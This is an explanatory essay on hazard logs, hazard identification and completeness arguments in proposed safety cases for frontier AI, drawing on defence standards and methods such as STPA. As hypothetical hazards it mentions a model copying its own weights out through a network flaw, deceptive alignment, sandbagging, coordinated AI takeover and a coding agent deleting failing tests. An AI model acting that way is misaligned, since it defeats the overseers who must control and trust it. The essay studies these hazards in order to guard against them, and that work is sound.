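# Hazard identification and hazard logs in proposed safety cases for frontier AI

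## What a hazard log is and what it does in a safety case

A safety case is a document that argues step by step, from evidence, that people can use a system safely enough in a particular setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and petrochemical works, and in some of these industries a regulator must approve the document before granting a licence to build or operate. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, write them too. A safety case can address only hazards that people have identified, so engineers keep a hazard log, a register of identified hazards with the controls, evidence, owner and status of each, and base the safety case on it.

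The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of the AI proposals. Other industries long relied on design rules to assure safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the change to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that rules gave developers no incentive to assess their own systems comprehensively. A company that follows rules can leave much of the search for hazards to whoever wrote them, but one that has to argue for its own system must do the search itself and be able to show a reviewer what it found.

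### Hazard, hazardous event and risk

Feakins and colleagues take their vocabulary from ISO/IEC Guide 51:2014, an international guide for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

Suppose a language model has learned a working knowledge of dangerous pathogens from its training text. That knowledge is a hazard even if nobody asks about it. If a user gets around the model's refusals and obtains usable instructions, that is a hazardous event, although nobody has been hurt yet. The risk combines how likely people are to be harmed this way with how many would be harmed and how badly. Filtering the training text reduces the hazard, while better refusals and monitoring make the hazardous event less likely.

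Hazards are easy to confuse with hazardous events. Feakins and colleagues present "CBRN capabilities" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under scrutiny while pursuing other aims, as two hazardous events. By their own definitions, both look more like hazards. A capability is something a model has, and the event is somebody using it. An engineer cannot tell from a log entry that reads only "CBRN capabilities" what would have to happen for harm to follow, and so has no definite event to assign a probability to.

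British defence practice defines these terms differently. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), better known as Defence Standard 00-056, defines a hazard as any item, event, activity or situation that could cause injury or damage. An accident is an event or sequence of events that causes unintended harm, and an accident sequence is the chain of events that leads to an accident. The word "unintended" fits AI misuse badly, because a terrorist who uses a model to cause harm intends that harm. The Ministry requires contractors to consider deliberate electronic intrusion as a cause of hazards, but engineers have mostly treated safety and security as separate subjects and written a separate case for each.

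### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim about outcomes, which Buhl and colleagues call the objective. Their example is that the system's yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. An argument then breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The smallest claims are supported by evidence, which consists of observable facts such as test results, expert judgements and records of procedures. A safety case also needs a stated scope, which is the system, deployment and assumptions to which it applies.

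A reviewer therefore has to check whether the evidence supports each small claim, and whether the small claims, if true, are enough to establish the objective. A forgotten hazard can make them insufficient, because every claim in the document can be true and well evidenced while the system remains dangerous in a way that no claim covers.

Two notations are in common use. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws the argument as a flow chart, with rectangles for claims (which GSN calls "goals"), parallelograms for the strategy that splits one claim into several, and "solutions" that point to the evidence. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) uses the three elements in its name, but its "argument" is only the justification that ties a specific claim to a specific piece of evidence. Buhl and colleagues follow the GSN usage, in which the argument is the whole structure of claims.

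### What the log holds and who keeps it

Defence Standard 00-056 defines the hazard log as a "continually updated record" of a system's hazards, the accidents they might lead to and the steps in between, together with the risk management for each hazard and accident. Contractors must implement one and keep it accurate. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) gives project teams detailed instructions. It notes that some people find the name misleading because the log also covers accidents, controls and the reasons for accepting a risk. The suggested structure has five parts: an introduction that defines the system's scope of use and the severity and probability categories; accident data; hazard data; a statement of the system's current risk class; and a journal of the log's history.

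The table sets out the usual fields, with a hypothetical entry for an AI developer worried that a model could copy itself off the company's servers. (A model's weights are the numbers that make it up; whoever holds them can run it.)

| Field | What the UK Ministry of Defence asks for | Hypothetical AI entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique reference | H-07 |
| Description | The functions or components, and their states, that make up the hazard | AI agents work on a network that also holds the model's weights |
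| Cause | The accident sequence from hazard to accident | An agent finds an authentication flaw, copies the weights out and runs unmonitored elsewhere |
| Severity | The category of the related accident | Catastrophic |
| Likelihood | A target and a prediction, or a justified qualitative estimate | Improbable, with reasons |
| Controls | Measures in place, kept apart from measures only planned | In place: network isolation. Planned: cap on outbound data |
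| Evidence | Cross-references to analyses and reports | Report of an outside team that attacked the network |
| Owner | An owner for each control | Head of infrastructure; head of security |
| Status | Open, or closed with a justification | Open until the cap works |

Under the Ministry's procedure, the log's owner field needs care because no hazard has a single owner, other than the official with overall delegated authority. A hazard usually has several controls of different kinds. A design change may belong to the prime contractor, a training topic to the training authority and an operating procedure to the users. Somebody must still decide whether to accept the residual risk, which remains after the controls, or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues give that decision to a "risk owner" or duty holder. In British practice, the test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably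 practicable" (ALARP), which means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

In their example, a developer cannot remove all weapons-relevant material from the training data because there is too much data. It adds reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's ratings of its answers. Because that method is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it replies. The risk owner has to accept the risk that remains, and also a new risk, because training on people's ratings can make a model more sycophantic. A control meant to help close one entry in the hazard log can therefore add another.

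Under the Ministry of Defence procedure, only the log's administrator may add, edit or close entries. Everybody else on the project can read them, a safety committee reviews them regularly, and auditors and regulators may inspect them. The administrator may work for the contractor, the Ministry or a third party, and control of the log can pass to someone else when the system enters service. Nobody deletes entries. When a hazard no longer matters, the administrator closes its entry and marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with the justification beside it so that later readers can challenge it.

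Entries stay open, and ALARP arguments stay provisional, until the team has confirmed that every mitigation is complete. Equipment should not enter service or begin potentially hazardous trials until every risk has a formal ALARP declaration, though the Ministry allows rare exceptions under strict guidelines. It also warns project teams to agree on the log's structure before they enter any data, because the audit trail needed to make the log trustworthy also makes poor organisation very hard to fix later.

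Logs can be much simpler than this. The hazard log for the *Core Information Standard*, from Britain's National Health Service, is a spreadsheet attached to the clinical safety case report. It lists hazards, mitigations and a residual risk score. Software vendors and hospitals are expected to identify further mitigations when they write their own safety cases.

### How entries become claims

The Ministry's procedure describes the log as the "primary source" of the safety case's logical arguments. A diagram by Feakins and colleagues illustrates this for AI. Its top goal is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument for that goal has one branch for each identified hazardous event. Each branch contains goals about the controls the developer applied during development, at deployment and afterwards, and evidence supports each of those goals.

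Almost every field of entry H-07 would map onto such a diagram. The description and cause become the goal that the risk of the weights leaving the network is acceptably low. Each control becomes a goal beneath it, for instance that isolation stops an agent from reaching the storage servers, and the outside team's report becomes the solution under that. Owner and status have no separate box, but they determine whether the author may assert the goal. While the cap on outbound data is only planned, the author cannot yet state the claim that depends on it as fact.

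*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies an established method of hazard analysis to AI, likewise states that a developer has to break the overall danger down into individual risks before there are any claims to support. The step from the top goal to the branches also needs a side-claim to justify it, in this case that the branches leave nothing out. If a hazard is missing from the log, it gets no branch, and the diagram doesn't show the omission.

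Defence engineers have a partial check on this. Under Ministry of Defence rules, a contractor must be able to trace every safety requirement back to its source and forward to the evidence that the system meets it. If a requirement has no clear link to any hazard, the contractor may need to search the hazard analysis again for one it missed. The Ministry accepts that engineers may be unable to trace a requirement through to the software of a machine-learned system, and asks for alternative arguments in such cases so that the log stays valid. This would normally be the case for a frontier model, since nobody can point to the part of the network that implements "do not help with pathogens", so its log would rely heavily on tests of behaviour.

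### The proposals for frontier AI

Three bodies of work from 2024 shaped the AI discussion. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step framework modelled on older engineering methods such as failure modes and effects analysis. The framework covers only catastrophes, and a developer using it has to show that the probability of one during a fixed deployment window is below a threshold such as 0.1%. The second step replaces the vague claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of concrete unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the server. In the rest of the case, the developer argues that these outcomes will not occur because the AI cannot cause them (an inability argument), because control measures stop it, because it behaves reliably well, or because trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it.

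Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, followed in October with a paper on how companies and regulators could use safety cases. They distinguish a safety case, which concerns one system, from a safety framework, which is a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and mitigating severe risks from its models. A developer that bases its safety case on following its framework must also explain why doing so keeps risk acceptable.

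The third is the programme of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *Safety cases at AISI*, published in 2024, argued that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day, because every method for making such models safe depended on unsolved research problems. The institute therefore planned to publish sketches, which work out part of a safety case in detail and use guesses in place of missing experimental results. A sketch is easier to check for holes than a high-level argument, but it applies to fewer systems than a template, which is a general pattern that developers fill in themselves. The institute expected to need both sketches and templates. It began working with two frontier AI companies and with research groups including Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

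The institute's researchers have since published several such pieces, and safety engineers have criticized how they are constructed. Feakins and colleagues point to a CAE argument about cyberattacks in which the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" is linked directly to evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough.

The terms "hazard log" and "hazard register" do not appear in the framework of Clymer and colleagues, in the chapters where Buhl and colleagues define a safety case and its components, or in AISI's statement. This is odd, because AISI quotes its definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-056, and Buhl and colleagues credit theirs to the Ministry of Defence. The current issue of that standard requires a hazard log, which feeds into the safety argument.

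Both proposals include some listing of dangers. Clymer and colleagues specify unacceptable outcomes, and Buhl and colleagues include a "risk identification report" among their sample evidence, covering the method, a taxonomy of risks and external verification. Much of what a log records about controls and evidence would appear in the safety argument itself. However, the six steps in Clymer and colleagues' proposal don't assign an owner or a status to each unacceptable outcome. A risk identification report is also a finished document, whereas a log has open entries that somebody is supposed to close.

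Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are already well placed to keep hazard logs, since they run evaluations, write about safety concerns and publish system cards, the reports that accompany a new model and describe its risks. This seems optimistic, because a system card describes a model at release, when the developer has already decided to go ahead, whereas defence projects open their hazard logs at the earliest stage of design. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for more standardised system cards, includes a component called "Hazard Log". This is a structured list of potential harms, such as severe bias or privacy violations, found in testing and review before deployment. The safeguards against those harms go in a separate component of the card.

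## Deciding what goes on the list of hazards

AI developers mostly decide informally which hazards belong in the log. Their safety frameworks mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found no systematic method in them. Other industries have more orderly ways to begin, such as HAZID (hazard identification), a structured brainstorming session that engineers hold early in a project. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the participants name hazards, the events that could set them off, the likely consequences, and any existing or proposed controls.

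In the two main AI proposals from 2024, Clymer and colleagues make hazard identification part of a procedure, while Buhl and colleagues treat it as evidence that the developer attaches to the safety case.

### Six steps modelled on failure analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the model for the six steps of Clymer and colleagues, an engineer takes a system apart on paper, asks how each component could fail, and works out what each failure would do to the whole. A brake hose can split, for example, and the effect is that the car loses braking pressure. The steps for AI are:

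1. Define the "macrosystem" and the deployment decision. The macrosystem is everything the developer wants to deploy, including models, other software and the people who review flagged outputs. The decision might be to give 1,000 beta users access through a chat console.
2. Specify unacceptable outcomes, by replacing "won't cause a catastrophe" with a list of concrete events.
3. Justify deployment assumptions. These are claims about the setting, such as that companies with permission to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service.
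4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems, such as one AI agent and the classifier that monitors its outputs.
5. Look for ways in which a single subsystem could bring about an unacceptable outcome, and argue that each is unlikely.
6. Do the same for ways that arise only when subsystems interact.

The developer identifies outcomes in step 2 and the routes to them, which a defence engineer would call accident sequences, in steps 5 and 6. In FMEA, the engineer starts with the parts and works out the effects of their failure. A developer following the six steps fixes the outcomes before examining the parts, so it doesn't look for routes to outcomes that step 2 left out.

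One claim in the worked example is that all the model's weights will remain on the developer's servers. Weights can leave in several ways, so the developer splits the claim again. One resulting claim is that outsiders will not steal the weights without meaningful help from AI systems. This depends on how capable the thieves are and how good the developer's security is, not on how the AI behaves. The claim therefore becomes a deployment assumption in step 3, and outside auditors could test it by attacking the developer's security.

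The assumption covers only theft carried out without AI help. If a thief gets the company's own model to find a hole in the network, the developer has to deal with that theft in the later steps, along with the possibility that a model copies itself out. A hazard log would also keep ordinary theft as an open entry, probably under security. In the six steps, the assumption covers ordinary theft, and the developer doesn't return to it in the later search for dangers.

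In step 5 the developer also has to estimate how likely the routes are. If each of n subsystems had an independent probability p of reaching an unacceptable outcome, the total risk would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million copies with a one-in-a-million chance each, the total risk would be about 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this model, partly because developers react when they catch an attempt. They consider a strict policy of withdrawing all the developer's AI systems after the first clear and competent attempt is caught. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. Once attempts begin, the probability of a catastrophe is P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)] if attempts are independent.

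Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, the developer catches 9%, and the rest fail unnoticed. If the AI keeps trying, the chance that it succeeds before the developer catches it is 10%. To stay below a threshold of 0.1%, the developer would have to argue that the chance of any competent attempt during the deployment is below 1%. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, because an AI that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls. The result also depends on what counts as a competent attempt. One possible definition in the paper includes sending a request to a protein sequencing lab, a step that isolation or monitoring might prevent.

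*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that engineers cannot understand failures in a complex system by studying its components alone, because some properties emerge only from interactions. In Step 6, which is meant to catch failures caused by interactions, the developer looks for strategies that are easier for several subsystems together than for one, estimates whether the subsystems could carry them out, and predicts whether they would. Clymer and colleagues expect this to be much harder than assessing one subsystem. A developer can test one agent against its monitor, but would struggle to train a thousand AI systems to coordinate a takeover of a mock company.

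### Risk identification as evidence

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components (scope, objectives, arguments and evidence) and fill them in for a hypothetical model. The scope describes a trillion-parameter network that anyone with a free online account can use, and an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a staff member. It also allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software. If the model's abilities grow by more than that, the developer must write a new safety case.

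The objective is to limit the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths to one in ten million a year (10⁻⁷). To support this objective with an inability argument, the developer sets capability red lines, which are levels of dangerous ability the model must not reach.

The evidence includes hazard identification in the form of a risk identification report. A separate report records how the developer consulted experts to choose the red lines, including the experts' names and the results of the consultation. The rest of the evidence is test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a forecast of how much the model's capabilities will grow after release.

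A reviewer learns more from the identification report than from a bare list of outcomes, because the developer has to write down how it searched for hazards and have someone else check the search. Clymer and colleagues do not prescribe a method for step 2, and they leave outside scrutiny to a separate "risk case" by third-party experts.

However, the example does not connect its objective, which is a probability, to its red lines, which a model either crosses or does not. Connecting them would require estimating how likely a catastrophe is from a model that stays below every line. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a safety case built on their sketch would be sound, and they expect early safety cases to use qualitative objectives and proxies such as capability thresholds. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, chose a qualitative threshold because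 they thought a number would suggest a rigour that is out of reach.

### What counts as one entry

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, cover only cyber risk. Each entry on their list is a risk model that combines a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In their example, the AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. To test whether the system could raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer uses exercises in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a target system.

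Developers should evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, which involve the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system cannot help with those, it probably cannot help with harder ones. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for a model. A model could be poor at a beginner's task but good at one that experts find difficult.

Feakins and colleagues use the hazardous event as their unit, which they consider analogous to what AI researchers call a threat model. The table gives hypothetical entries for the same danger, an attack on a water company, under each of the four proposals.

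| Unit | The attack as an entry | What it makes easy to test | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable outcome (Clymer and colleagues) | AI systems cause a city to lose its water supply | Whether a red team can find any route to the outcome | Harm below the catastrophic threshold; who or what starts the attack |
| Capability red line (Buhl and colleagues) | The model can find and exploit flaws in industrial control software | The model by itself, before release | Who has access, and with which tools; accidents that need no dangerous skill |
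| Risk model (Goemans and colleagues) | A technical non-expert uses the model to break into a water company's control system | Whether the model raises a particular kind of attacker to a higher level of skill | Attacks with no human attacker; more attacks at the same level of skill |
| Hazardous event (Feakins and colleagues) | The model gives an attacker working code for breaking into the control system | Whether each control would prevent or stop the event | Other events that nobody has described |

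Goemans and colleagues acknowledge both blind spots in their row. They call for further work on attacks that AI makes larger or more frequent, and on AI systems that act autonomously. AISI describes the template as a proof of concept and says that a full safety case would also need sociotechnical arguments, for instance that the organisation has an appropriate safety culture and staff with the right training.

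Another problem is that unacceptable outcomes can sit at different points in the same accident sequence. Clymer and colleagues list both "AI system weights won't leave the server" and "AI systems will not develop weapons of mass destruction". Losing the weights does no physical harm in itself, but it could lead to the development of such weapons. A developer that adds the risks of the two outcomes may therefore count some catastrophes twice.

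A hazard log can record all four units, with the hazardous event as the entry, the outcome as the related accident, the attacker and method as part of the cause, and the capability test as evidence. This takes more work than listing red lines, but it lets a reviewer see what a test result is evidence about. If a model later crosses a red line, the entry still describes the event that the remaining controls have to prevent.

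### Whether a hazard has to be catastrophic

Both 2024 proposals cover only catastrophes, but they set different thresholds. Clymer and colleagues give billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples. Buhl and colleagues define catastrophic risk in terms of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, although their sample objective counts any event with 1,000 deaths. The tolerated probabilities differ even more. For a deployment lasting a year, the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as an example is ten thousand times the one in ten million in the other paper. These figures are only illustrations, but somebody has to choose the figures for a real safety case, and the choice affects which hazards the developer looks for.

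Feakins and colleagues give the example of goal misspecification, in which the goal a developer gives a system differs from what the developer wanted. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, when people could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths, or when the system is superintelligent and scheming. They then ask, "If so, who decides?" They also mention sycophancy, which could amplify bias or cause psychological harm without coming close to causing a catastrophe.

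Goal misspecification is a hazard at any scale under definitions that leave severity to the risk assessment. For example, a coding agent told to make all the tests pass might delete the ones that fail. The fault is the same in a hobby project as in a power station's software. If a developer logs only catastrophic hazards, it has to judge their severity before anyone has analysed them, and it may discard minor incidents that would have revealed the fault. Adding a severity field to the log avoids this, because the developer can include hazards of any scale and a safety case about catastrophes can draw on the severe entries.

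Clymer and colleagues chose the narrower scope to address the most extreme dangers, though they note that safety cases could also deal with harmful bias. Buhl and colleagues chose it because they follow the priorities of developers' safety frameworks. The top goal in Feakins and colleagues' own example is to avoid catastrophic impact, so their complaint seems to be mainly about the missing boundary. Some companies consider a wider range of hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a list of potential hazards from the chipmaker NVIDIA that includes at-scale discrimination alongside cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation.

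Buhl and colleagues say that regulators typically set a safety case's objectives where there is regulation. Otherwise, they say, developers can choose their own, and reviewers should assess the choice. Goemans and colleagues assume that someone outside the safety case has already decided how much risk is acceptable, taking the benefits of AI into account. Feakins and colleagues want regulators, users and developers all to help decide how much residual risk to tolerate. None of them says when the person filling in the log should stop adding hazards.

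### Hazards that depend on the context of use

A second objection is that a list of capabilities leaves out the setting in which people use the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) holds that safety depends on context, and that general-purpose models have shifted the debate from context to capability. Habli also co-wrote the critique with Feakins and Morgan. The BIG argument is balanced (it weighs safety against other values such as privacy), integrated (it joins social and ethical questions to technical ones) and grounded (it builds on established safety practice).

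One of their examples is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hazard is a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. This can make the patient's blood pressure dangerously high or low, or disturb the heart's rhythm. In tests on patient cases, the model recommended a large change 35% of the time, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers retrained the model with adjusted inputs and a penalty for such changes in the training objective, which reduced the figure to 8%. A list of dangerous capabilities would be unlikely to include this hazard, because the hospital wants the system to recommend doses.

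Another example is a satellite that detects wildfires. Its two hazards are that the emergency services miss a fire and that they respond to one that does not exist. These hazards lead directly to testable requirements, such as identifying 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures.

Habli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to weapons. They discuss a Google DeepMind threshold for models that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. In their view, a general-purpose model cannot produce this harm on its own, because the non-expert must also intend harm and have the necessary resources. This fairly describes how the harm would come about, but it gives a developer little reason to leave the hazard off the list, because a company that opens a model to the public has to assume that some users will have both the intent and the resources.

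Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities are concerning in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight. They want developers to make sure, with high confidence, that models do not behave in these ways, and to assess the safety risk as soon as the deployment context is clear. Buhl and colleagues, in turn, grant that capabilities are "far from the only risk factor" and that a safety case may also need arguments about system failures in high-risk settings or the diffuse effects of widespread use. They focus on capabilities because developers' frameworks do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found the same emphasis in many company frameworks in 2026, and warned that it can obscure how a model's configuration, means of access and integration into other products affect the risk.

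Listing hazards is difficult in practice for a general-purpose model because it can be used in too many contexts to cover them all. NVIDIA keeps a repository of hazards that it has mapped to its assets, using stakeholder consultation, market data and databases of AI incidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the company as calling this approach suitable for a model with well-defined capabilities and a known use. For frontier models, NVIDIA drew up a list through its own risk analysis and checked it against published research.

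A developer can divide the work in a similar way, by logging the hazards common to most uses and leaving the rest to the hospitals and businesses that deploy the model. Britain's National Health Service already does something like this when it expects software vendors and hospitals to add to its own safety work. Deployers then need to know what the developer has left to them, which is one reason Buhl and colleagues give for stating the scope of a safety case.

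## Arguing that the list is complete

Suppose a developer lists ten unacceptable outcomes and shows that each has a 0.01% chance of happening during the deployment. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰, or about 0.10%, just inside the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues use as an example of an acceptable threshold. If the developer forgot an eleventh outcome with a probability of 0.05%, the true total is 1 − (0.9999¹⁰ × 0.9995), or about 0.15%. Nothing in the safety case would reveal the omission, because its figures are all correct for the ten outcomes listed.

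The developer would have to halve the probability of each of the ten listed outcomes to bring the true total back to 0.10%, but it has no reason to do so because its own calculation already meets the threshold. It could leave a margin for forgotten outcomes, such as by requiring the listed ones to total no more than 0.05%. Someone would then have to argue that the forgotten outcomes fit within the margin, which is hard without knowing what they are.

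### Completeness claims in the cyber template

Wherever the template by Goemans and colleagues breaks a claim into parts, it includes an explicit side-claim that the breakdown is adequate. Three of these side-claims (C1.X, C2.x and C3.x) concern the list of hazards.

C1.X belongs to the top of a full safety case, where the developer divides the overall risk into domains such as cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. C1.X is the claim that the developer has found all the major domains, and that the risks from them are acceptable both individually and together. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support it mainly with assessments by third parties, including governments, and perhaps with a standard hazard analysis. The second part of the claim is hard to check because their template uses a qualitative threshold. In the calculation above, a reviewer can work out that the threshold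 allows at most ten outcomes at 0.01% each, but a reviewer can't add up risks in this way when experts have only judged each one "acceptable".

Within the cyber domain, the template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones, and C2.x is the claim that these cover every possibility. Since "novel" here means "not conventional", this is true by definition, and Goemans and colleagues offer no evidence for it. Any list can be made complete by adding an entry for everything else. The harder claim to support is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks. Developers may be unable to foresee such attacks, let alone test for them, so the template relies on monitoring after release. The division is still useful because it gives unknown attacks a place in the diagram, where a reviewer can ask about them.

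C3.x is the claim that the developer has justified its selection of risk models for conventional attacks. The attackers range from novices to well-resourced states, the methods include phishing and writing malware, and the targets range from poorly defended systems to hardened infrastructure. A developer could put these in a grid. Five kinds of attacker, six methods and four kinds of target would give 120 combinations, and the developer could give a reason for each one it left out. The grid would cover every combination of the listed categories, but it would be complete only if the developer had listed every relevant kind of attacker, method and target.

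The evidence for C3.x (E3.1) is risk modelling by authoritative third parties, or outside validation of the developer's own modelling. Goemans and colleagues give a defeater for this evidence (D3.1), which is that governments may keep attack methods secret for national security reasons. Outside experts could therefore approve a list without knowing about a method that an intelligence agency knows. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. This could fill the gap for the developer, but a reviewer without a security clearance would have to take the result on trust.

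Lower down, the template has five more side-claims, which are about the tests. One is that the developer has identified all the key reasons why a test might understate the model's abilities. Goemans and colleagues assume this without giving evidence, although it is not true by definition. They also treat every claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work might assign probabilities instead. If a reviewer were 95% confident in each of the seven side-claims other than C2.x, and these judgements were independent, the reviewer should be only about 70% confident that all seven are true. That does not imply a 30% chance of catastrophe, since an argument's conclusion can be true even if one of its side-claims is false. But an estimated risk of 0.1% would then rest on assumptions that are much less certain than the estimate implies.

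### Whether testing the easiest attacks is enough

If the template's shortcut worked, an incomplete list could be enough, because a model that failed at the "easiest" attacks would probably also fail at harder ones, including those nobody had listed.

The shortcut works only if attacks rank in the same order of difficulty for the model as for people. But software can easily search a million lines of code for one kind of mistake, a task that would exhaust a person.

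The developer also has to know that it has found the easiest attacks. This too is a completeness claim, but a narrower one, because an unlisted attack matters only if it is easier than every attack on the list. Secret methods could defeat this claim, as they could C3.x.

Even if both conditions hold, the shortcut works only while the model fails the tests. Once it passes the easiest one, the developer needs the full list again. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* already counts sophisticated offensive cyber capabilities among the dangers of frontier AI in 2026, so the developer of a leading model can't assume that it will fail the tests.

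Goemans and colleagues write that frontier systems are so opaque and open-ended, and can take so many different actions, that it is hard to claim that any safety analysis is complete. They call dealing with this uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. They propose research on whether several pieces of evidence that are each inadequate can be adequate together, and on how to update an assessment as new evidence arrives.

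### Workshops, guidewords and catalogues

A developer that cannot prove its list is complete can at least show that it searched systematically. The simplest established method is the HAZID workshop. Its weakness as evidence is that the minutes don't show whether the discussion ended because participants had covered every hazard or because they had run out of time or ideas.

Other methods give the participants prompts. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each parameter of a system. If the parameter is the number of suspicious conversations that a monitor sends to human reviewers, "no" suggests an outage, "more" suggests so many alerts that tired reviewers approve them unread, and "less" suggests that somebody has made the monitor too lenient. The Structured What-If Technique combines guidewords with "what if" questions. With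 these methods, someone reviewing the analysis can check whether the participants applied every prompt to every part of the system, but not whether they thought of every answer.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that frontier AI strains such methods, because engineers developed them for bounded systems with predictable behaviour. Catalogues of AI risks can reduce blind spots but may also give a misleading impression of completeness. Many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted public attention. Incident databases also cannot include accidents that have not happened yet.

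The same paper says that a risk register should record the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used and each later change. A reviewer who reads "we found no other hazards" can then see how thorough the search was.

Developers publish little of this. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found only unstructured methods in the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. By 2026, some company frameworks also covered tendencies such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests, but many still neglected the setting in which a model works. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* classes this neglect as a shortcoming in implementation, which companies could correct with existing methods. It classes the search for unknown risks and unprecedented events as a challenge to traditional risk management itself.

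### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more demanding method, common in aviation, rail and defence. It treats accidents as failures of control, so the analysts study the instructions that people and machines give one another as well as the parts that might break. It has four stages:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The analysts list the losses that stakeholders will not accept, and then the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case conditions, which is narrower than "a potential source of harm".
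2. Model the control structure. They draw a diagram of the controllers, which can be people, teams or programs, with the commands each one gives (its "control actions") and the feedback it receives.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. For every control action, they ask about four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.
4. Identify loss scenarios. They work out what could cause each unsafe action to happen.

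In an invented example, the loss is that people outside the company die. The hazard is that someone who intends harm can use the model for a dangerous task without effective safeguards. The diagram includes a release team, which receives test results from the evaluators and reports of misuse from the monitoring staff. One of the team's control actions is to widen access to the model. The table applies the four questions of the third stage to this action.

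| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The team never gives outside security researchers access, so a flaw in the safeguards goes unnoticed until the public launch |
| Somebody takes it, and it causes a hazard | The team opens the model to the public although users know a way around its refusals |
| Somebody takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The team adds a million accounts before the monitoring staff have switched on monitoring for them |
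| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The team gives partner companies a version without safeguards for a month's trial and forgets to withdraw it |

In the fourth stage, the analysts might find that the event in the third row could happen because the team's dashboard marks monitoring as "ready" once engineers have installed it, whether or not it is running. A list of dangerous capabilities would not contain this hazard, because the model has done nothing unusual. The first row is also easy to miss, since a cautious team would normally consider withholding access the safe choice.

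In the third stage, the analysts don't consider whether a safeguard already exists. This prevents them from dropping an entry because they assume somebody has dealt with it. They also record which hazards each unsafe action could lead to, so a reviewer can trace an entry in the log back to a loss.

STPA is useful for a completeness argument mainly because it gives the search a definite size. Analysts ask four questions about each control action, so a diagram with 30 control actions produces 120 questions, and a reviewer can see whether each has an answer. The diagram can still be wrong. If the analysts leave out a controller, such as a cloud provider that also grants access to the model, they never ask the four questions about its actions. If they leave out a loss in the first stage, they may dismiss an action that leads to it as harmless. STPA thus replaces the claim that the analysts have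 thought of every hazard with the claim that they have drawn the whole system, which outsiders can check more easily.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found that STPA can identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss. It recommends using the method to complement capability thresholds and model evaluations, or to check their coverage. This need not take much staff time. In a Google pilot that the paper cites, two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The result is encouraging, but that judgement was made in hindsight, and a frontier model has far more possible uses than an ordinary software service.

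### What a failed search is worth

With every method, searchers eventually stop finding new hazards. AISI argues that this negative evidence needs a positive argument to support it, for instance that a red team was "well-incentivised and sufficiently capable".

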